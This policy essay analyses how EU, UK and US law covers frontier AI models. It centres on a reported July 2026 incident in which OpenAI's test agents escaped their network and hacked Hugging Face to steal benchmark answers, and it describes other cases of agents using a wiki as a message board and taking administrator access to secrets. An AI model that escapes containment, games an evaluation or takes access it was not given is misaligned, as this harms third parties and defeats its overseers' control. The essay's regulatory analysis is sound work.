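NIS2 lists cloud computing, but not AI development, among the activities it covers. Its recitals count software sold as an online service as cloud computing, so a company that sells access to a model over the internet could be a cloud provider under the directive. This reading seems sound. If so, the company would have to protect its systems and report serious incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, to the national authority where it has its main EU establishment. These duties would cover the model's security and availability, but would not require the company to test whether the model could harm others.

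DORA has applied since January 2025 and replaces the equivalent parts of NIS2 for banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms must test their systems, report major incidents, keep a register of their technology contracts, and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports an important function.

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee suppliers directly. They published the first list of 19 critical providers in November 2025, after collecting firms' registers to see who depended on whom (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The choice rests on four criteria:

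1. how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect the financial system
2. how important the firms that rely on it are
3. whether they rely on it for critical or important functions
4. how hard it would be to replace

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups the 19 critical ICT third-party providers into large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*), and it still had 19 names in July 2026 (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but they qualified as cloud providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI were not on the list.

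EU overseers have weaker tools than British regulators, who can write binding rules for a supplier. An EU overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a supplier that won't cooperate, but it can only recommend changes to the supplier's practices. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend or end their contracts with it.

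### America's 16 sectors

The US government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, food, hospitals, water, financial services and information technology. Presidents set the list by directive, in 2013 and again in 2024, so it divides work among agencies without giving them new powers. Each sector has a lead agency. The Treasury leads on financial services, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads on water, and CISA leads on several sectors, including information technology. AI has no sector of its own, and AI developers fit best under information technology.

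CISA mostly gives advice. It publishes warnings, scans networks for operators who ask, and helps after attacks. Its binding operational directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. A power company can ignore CISA's advice but must follow the electricity sector's own mandatory security standards.

Without a suitable statute, an agency can fail to impose security rules on a sector even when it tries. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the requirement, a federal appeals court put it on hold, and the EPA withdrew it within months. Water systems are among the most likely targets for an attacker with a capable AI model, because many are small and few employ a security specialist.

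CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, gives CISA one compulsory power. Operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, and CISA can subpoena an organisation that fails to report. The duties depend on a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in 2024. CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

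The proposed rule would cover companies above the small-business size limits in any of the 16 sectors, so it would probably include Anthropic and OpenAI as information technology companies. In that form, CIRCIA would require Anthropic to tell a federal agency within three days if foreign spies copied the weights of Mythos 5, even if nobody had been hurt. The three state AI laws don't require this.

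### The vulnerability clearinghouse

President Trump's June order added a voluntary scheme to address the use of AI models in attacks. Section 2(d), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The section is an almost direct response to Mythos. If several companies scan the same software with powerful models, they will find many of the same flaws, and the volunteers who maintain the software may receive thousands of reports at once.

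Suppose a cloud company, a bank and a government laboratory all start scanning the same software, which thousands of hospitals use. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scans so that they did not duplicate or disrupt each other. It would then confirm that a reported flaw was real, rank its urgency against other flaws, and help get the fix to the hospitals.

Installing the fix is the last step. It matters most and may be the hardest. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model can help them turn that information into a working attack. A large bank might install the fix overnight, but a small hospital might take two months and be more exposed during that time than it was before the fix came out. The clearinghouse cannot make anyone write or install a fix. In June the Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed open questions about who would join, who would govern the clearinghouse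 and what members would have to do.

Section 2(c) directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Distributing fixes is probably safer than distributing the models, since each extra organisation with a Mythos-class model creates another opportunity for misuse. But small utilities often run old or customised software that nobody else will scan, and those that do would need a model or a specialist who has one.

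The British government has taken a simpler route with its own software. Narayan reports that two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government did not need a clearinghouse for this because the departments control the code.

### How financial supervisors responded to Mythos

Financial supervisors were among the first officials to react to Mythos Preview. Within days of Anthropic's announcement in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks in Washington to warn them about the model. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey publicly called it a serious new cyber risk, and, according to press reports, the European Central Bank planned to question banks about their defences.

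Bank supervisors did not need new powers to respond to Mythos. They can ask a bank almost anything about its security and expect an answer, because they can restrict its business. They had no comparable power over Anthropic, so they concentrated on the banks and treated Mythos as something an attacker might use. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing, so other banks had to prepare for a tool that most of them could not try.

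Bessent's interest also helps explain why Trump put the Treasury in charge of both the clearinghouse and the voluntary testing scheme, even though it has little expertise in testing models. The Treasury was already the lead agency for the financial sector, and its Secretary had already spoken to the banks.

Dependence got less attention. The British designations came a month after Fable 5's withdrawal, but the withdrawal probably did not prompt them, because they concerned cloud services and followed a period of evidence gathering.

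### What resilience tests miss about a model

Infrastructure regulators collect three main kinds of evidence, and each says more about the organisation than about any model it uses.

**Dependency maps** show who relies on whom. EU firms keep the registers that DORA requires, and British firms must report more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters. But a bank can buy Claude through AWS or Google Cloud, and a map based on contracts may show only the cloud provider, which other banks also use. The EU requirement to list important subcontractors helps, but it covers only services that support critical or important functions. A useful map of AI dependence would record the model and version used for each task, and the model that would replace it.

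**Penetration tests** show whether attackers can get in. DORA requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo a test at least every three years in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. The Bank of England runs a similar scheme called CBEST. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, these tests are realistic about a bank's defenders, but a bank that held off a team of human specialists in 2025 has learned little about whether it could hold off an attacker using Mythos 5. Its next test might not come until 2028. Testing more often, with testers who use the strongest available models, would fix much of this.

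Scenario tests assess how an organisation would cope with a disruption. British regulators can require them from designated suppliers, along with self-assessments, staged incident reports and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. British banks must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the longest disruption they think their customers and the financial system could bear.

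These tests work well for a service that is either running or not, but a model can change while it stays available. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked more harmless programming requests, so a bank's developers might have found it less useful even though Anthropic had fully restored the service. If ten banks use the same model to detect fraud, they may all miss the same new kind of fraud in the same week without an outage. A bank would also want to know whether an agent tends to exceed its permissions before giving it access to payments. A propensity evaluation might show this, but a standard penetration test doesn't measure it.

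### A bank that lost Fable 5

Merrow, a hypothetical London bank, has subsidiaries in Frankfurt and New York. Its software flags 6,000 suspicious payments a day. A Claude model reads each one, clears 5,000, and passes the other 1,000 to 20 analysts, who can handle 50 each. On Wednesday 10 June 2026, Merrow switches from Claude Opus 4.8 to the new Fable 5. On Friday night, it loses access to the model because of the US export order.

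The order did not cover Opus 4.8, so Merrow could switch back in an hour if it had kept its old set-up on the Wednesday. If it had deleted that set-up and needed four days to test a replacement, 20,000 payments would pile up. With no replacement, the backlog would reach about 90,000 before Fable returned. This was a mild case because the model was three days old and a slightly weaker one was still on sale. An order against every Claude model would have been much worse for a bank that had used them for years.

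In Britain, the PRA and the FCA could have asked Merrow for a report and required it to get payments moving within its impact tolerance. They had no power over Anthropic because the Treasury had not designated any supplier by 12 June. If it had designated Anthropic, the regulators could have demanded a plan for warning customers and helping them move to another model. That would have been useful, but they could not have authorised Anthropic to break American law. The resilience bill was still going through Parliament, and most of it would not apply to banks in any case.

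Merrow's Frankfurt subsidiary would have been in much the same position. DORA required it to have an exit plan if the service supported an important function, and to report the disruption if it counted as a major incident. European overseers had no formal authority over Anthropic, which was not on DORA's list of critical providers. Even if it had been, the strongest sanction would have been to make Merrow stop using its models, which would not have restored the bank's access. The AI Act deals with the risks a model creates, so it gave the Commission no power to keep one available. The Commission could only object, and it warned that the controls should not be discriminatory.

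The New York subsidiary had the most powerful regulators. American banks must tell their federal supervisor within 36 hours about a computer failure that seriously disrupts their business, whatever caused it. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, supervisors can examine a company that does certain work for a bank, roughly as if the bank were doing the work itself. That work includes clerical and bookkeeping tasks, and reading payment alerts is arguably one of them, so supervisors might have been able to examine Anthropic without designating it first. CIRCIA would not have applied even if its rule had been in force, because the statute defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and Anthropic turned the model off to comply with an order that was presumably lawful until a court said otherwise.

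But the bank supervisors could not lift the order. Only the Commerce Department could, and the Treasury does not review export licence applications, although it is responsible for the resilience of the financial sector.

Commerce could have used its existing tools to limit the damage to infrastructure by exempting vetted banks, hospitals and utilities, including their foreign employees, on the first day. Two weeks later it did roughly that for Mythos 5 and more than a hundred American companies and agencies. A long delay, like the 180 days the Pentagon gave its own staff to remove Claude when it excluded Anthropic in March, would have made little sense for Commerce, which feared that foreign military intelligence services might use the models.

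## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, tested against each frame

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) treats the intrusion as a crime by an unknown attacker who had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an open one. The company reported it to law enforcement.

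Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had broken in during a test, without anyone telling them to. The incident, which had looked like misuse, was a loss of control. The damage was the same, but the ordinary law against hacking had become very hard to use.

### What the two companies disclosed

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. To measure their full capability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It believed it had isolated the test network, but the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to take them so they could cheat on the test.

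According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's main admissions in its August technical report were that the prototype had driven most of the intrusion and that the company's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind it.

Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. California's complaint against OpenAI puts its length at about two and a half days, perhaps counting only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face. The agents took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download, but it had to rebuild the machines the agents had entered. On 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. OpenAI later found that its models had also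 used four accounts on other services. Neither company reported any injuries.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. In July the company said its own security team had discovered the activity. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the complaint as relying on OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff had noticed something odd on their own network without knowing where it led. The difference matters because reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident.

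Similar cases came out over the next few months:

- **Anthropic.** On 31 July Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported.
- **RubyGems.** In September independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted this registry of software packages in May. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.
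- **DseWiki.** OpenAI's agents used this German-language wiki as a message board.
- **OpenAI's own systems.** In one case, agents got administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys.

OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It has also warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

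### Who could have acted

Only California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act could have required OpenAI to tell an official about the intrusion, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that neither applied. Hugging Face might have had its own reporting duties. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company has 72 hours to notify its regulator if an intruder reaches personal data and puts people at risk.

| Frame | Who had to be told | Who could investigate | Who could order a change | Main obstacle |
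|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking law | Nobody | FBI | A court | No person intended the break-in |
| June cybersecurity order | Nobody | CAISI and the NSA, if OpenAI agreed | Nobody | Voluntary, and aimed at releases |
| Export controls | Nobody | Commerce Department | Commerce, over foreign access | No foreign user was involved |
| Supply chain law | Nobody | Agencies that buy from OpenAI | Those agencies, over their purchases | Concerns only what the government buys |
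| Consumer protection | Nobody | FTC and state attorneys general | A court | The main victim was another company |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, in some cases | Attorney General | Nobody, as it provides only for fines | Nobody was hurt |
| Critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | CISA, once its rule applies | CISA | Nobody | The duty falls on the victim |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, if the incident was "serious" | AI Office | European Commission | Exemption for testing |
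| UK arrangements | Nobody | AISI, if OpenAI agreed | Nobody | No statute on frontier models |

### A hacking law that needs a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. 1030) is the main US law against hacking. It protects almost any computer connected to the internet, so Hugging Face's servers qualify. Three of its offences come closest to the facts:

1. **Taking information.** A person "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.
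2. **Reckless damage.** A person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it.
3. **Deliberate damage.** A person knowingly sends a program or command and thereby intentionally causes damage.

The agents' conduct fits the first offence almost exactly, but the Act punishes people and companies, and a company's intentions are those of the people who work for it. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack practice targets inside a sealed network, not Hugging Face.

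The offence used to require only that a person act "knowingly". In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" so that prosecutors would not pursue people who accessed someone else's files by accident.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to spread quietly between computers. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Act in 1991, holding that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. This would help a case against a developer that sent an agent into another company's system and did not expect the damage it caused. It does not help against OpenAI, whose staff did not intend the access either.

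Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, since it had warning signs weeks before the attack. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but the Supreme Court said in a 2011 patent case that this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Poor monitoring is usually only carelessness, and even proof of knowledge might not satisfy a statute that requires intent. The argument would be stronger against a company that repeated the same test with the same defences after July, because it would have a good idea of what might happen.

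Hugging Face could also sue under the Act, which allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000. The rebuilding work could easily exceed that. But Hugging Face would have to prove one of the offences, and the Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. The company also seems not to want to sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record.

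The FBI can open an investigation based on Hugging Face's complaint and get subpoenas and search warrants before anyone knows whether a person intended the intrusion. If it then finds that nobody did, it has no case, however careless OpenAI was. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would create the same problem, because its basic offence requires a person to intend to get access and to know that they have no permission.

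### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's computer crime law requires only that a person act "knowingly", a slightly easier standard. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under it. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the section prevents a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

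Section 1714.46 probably does less than LASST needs. It bars the most obvious defence, "the AI did it", but not "we did not know", and LASST still has to prove the offence itself. The section also applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. It would have been much more useful if Hugging Face had sued.

On the question of knowledge, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The August admissions partly support this, but knowing that agents misbehave in general falls short of knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers.

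Attorney General Rob Bonta avoided the problem in his own suit on 16 November by relying on public nuisance and deception, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety.

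He is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation, and the total would depend heavily on what a court counted as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a small sum for the company. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 Californians who had read a misleading promise about safety, the total would be $250 million. The injunction probably matters more than a fine of either size.

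According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's earlier subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A lawsuit gives him a better chance of getting the rest of what he asked for, because a judge can order a party to hand over evidence.

Fifteen attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had already told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to stop such tests until it could show they were safe. The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop the tests, but destroying records after receiving it would have been very risky.

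The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI did not release it, but the mistake is understandable because the consumer statutes the coalition cites cover products that people can buy.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape

The EU had the widest formal powers, but the Commission could not use them until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended, although the duties they enforce had applied for nearly a year. In October, the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic started an argument over whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

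Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The intrusion had affected customers in the EU.

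The comparison is a good reason for some official to have power over the laboratory, but it does not show that the AI Act provides that power. The Act applies when a company supplies a model commercially, and OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was not commercial supply.

The Commission has a better argument, which does not depend on the escape. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July, the day the attack began. If the sale included Europe, Article 55 already required OpenAI to manage the risks of Sol's development and keep it secure. A model that breaks out of its test network is fair evidence that the company did neither well enough. The argument is weaker for the prototype, which did most of the hacking and which OpenAI says it never meant to release.

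The same problem undermines the Commission's strongest threat. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models, KIberblick reported. Recalling Sol would take it away from European customers who were using it with its safeguards on, but would not affect the prototype, which no customer had and which OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted. A recall is therefore a poor remedy for a laboratory accident, though it makes sense as a bargaining threat.

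The Commission also cannot easily object to the kind of test OpenAI was running. The Code of Practice suggests that evaluators may need models with few or no safeguards, for the same reason that OpenAI removed them. The Commission's complaint has to be about how OpenAI contained the test.

Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, but filed no formal report on RubyGems and did not report the wiki incident. KIberblick, however, writes that the Commission confirmed a report on the wiki incident.

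OpenAI could defend a narrow approach. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Agents leaving messages on a wiki would not meet that test, and the RubyGems incident might not either. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is stricter because it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches. Regnier warned companies that incident reports "are not just a tick-box".

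### Safeguards pointed at the public

In the US, CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 shortly before the attack. The testers may have done their job well, but they were considering what the public might do with Sol, and the harm came from OpenAI's own laboratory, where Sol was running with its refusals turned down. The prototype would never have come up for review, because the June order's 30-day period begins only when a developer plans to release a model to others.

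The order's classified benchmark also requires someone to run tests similar to ExploitGym. The NSA's networks are presumably better isolated than OpenAI's were, but a capable model could treat the government's test the same way.

Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would normally have taken days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. The June order is meant to give selected partners early access to strong models, but an official choosing those partners in June might not have thought of Hugging Face.

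Export controls would have been even less useful. In June, Commerce had restricted two Anthropic models over a jailbreak that, as far as anyone has shown, harmed nobody. If it had sent OpenAI a similar letter after the Hugging Face intrusion, foreigners would have lost access to Sol, but Americans would have kept testing the prototype in the same laboratory.

Supply chain law also fits this incident poorly. An agency could have declined to buy from a company that lost control of its agents. But on the D.C. Circuit's reading, the special power to exclude a supplier covers Anthropic's refusals more easily than OpenAI's loss of control, which would probably worry most buyers more.

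In Britain, AISI had already tested Sol's ability to carry out long attacks, and OpenAI cited the results in its July announcement. But AISI had no right to examine the intrusion. OpenAI chose two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The British government responded in October, when ministers said they might use the resilience bill to cover loss of control, including through reports of near misses.

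### Whether developers should have to report

Outsiders brought several of these incidents to light. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case about four months after it happened, and the figure of 80 incidents became public through California's lawsuit. The EU's scientific panel has told the Commission that companies may be leaving many more unreported.

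The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, which would require developers of the largest models to report incidents. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate reports since October, but it has no statute of its own and depends on agencies such as the FTC to enforce that demand.

OpenAI's alternative is to do more voluntarily. In September it announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster and disclosed further cases. These steps are useful, but OpenAI decides what counts as misaligned behaviour and can change the framework whenever it likes.

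The hardest part of writing a mandatory reporting rule is setting the threshold. A rule limited to deaths and injuries would not have covered the July intrusion. A duty to report whenever an agent enters someone else's computer without permission would have covered it, along with Anthropic's three cases. But that duty would not have covered the incidents in which agents got administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, which may have been a better warning of what was coming. A rule on near misses would cover those too.

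Developers could object that such a rule would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. At current rates the number seems manageable. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, an agency would receive about eight reports a week. The objection will get stronger as companies run more agents, and officials could then accept monthly summaries of the minor cases.

A more serious objection is that companies might record less if their reports can end up in a lawsuit. Bonta has already used OpenAI's own publications against it. CIRCIA's approach is a possible compromise. It generally stops regulators from punishing a company using information they learned solely from its report, but they can still act on evidence from elsewhere. The same protection for AI incidents would make it harder to punish some careless developers, but earlier and franker reports would probably justify that.

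Early reports can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models had found flaws in software that other companies use, and criminals could have exploited those flaws if a report had leaked before anyone fixed them. A first report could leave out the technical details and cover only who had been affected and whether the agents were still running.

Companies also complain about overlapping duties. From January 2027, one serious incident could require reports to three states, on different deadlines, as well as to the AI Office. A single federal form would help, and the state laws already allow for one. Congress would have to decide which agency receives it. CISA is used to handling incident reports but has lost a third of its staff, while CAISI has people who understand the models but no power to demand anything.

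A duty to tell victims might have helped more in July than a duty to tell an agency. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the attack without learning whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI had the models, their instructions and the logs. A federal rule could require a developer to warn any organisation whose systems its agents have entered as soon as it finds out, even if the formal report comes later. OpenAI has since voluntarily given such warnings to dozens of organisations, so the rule would mostly affect companies that would not otherwise give them.
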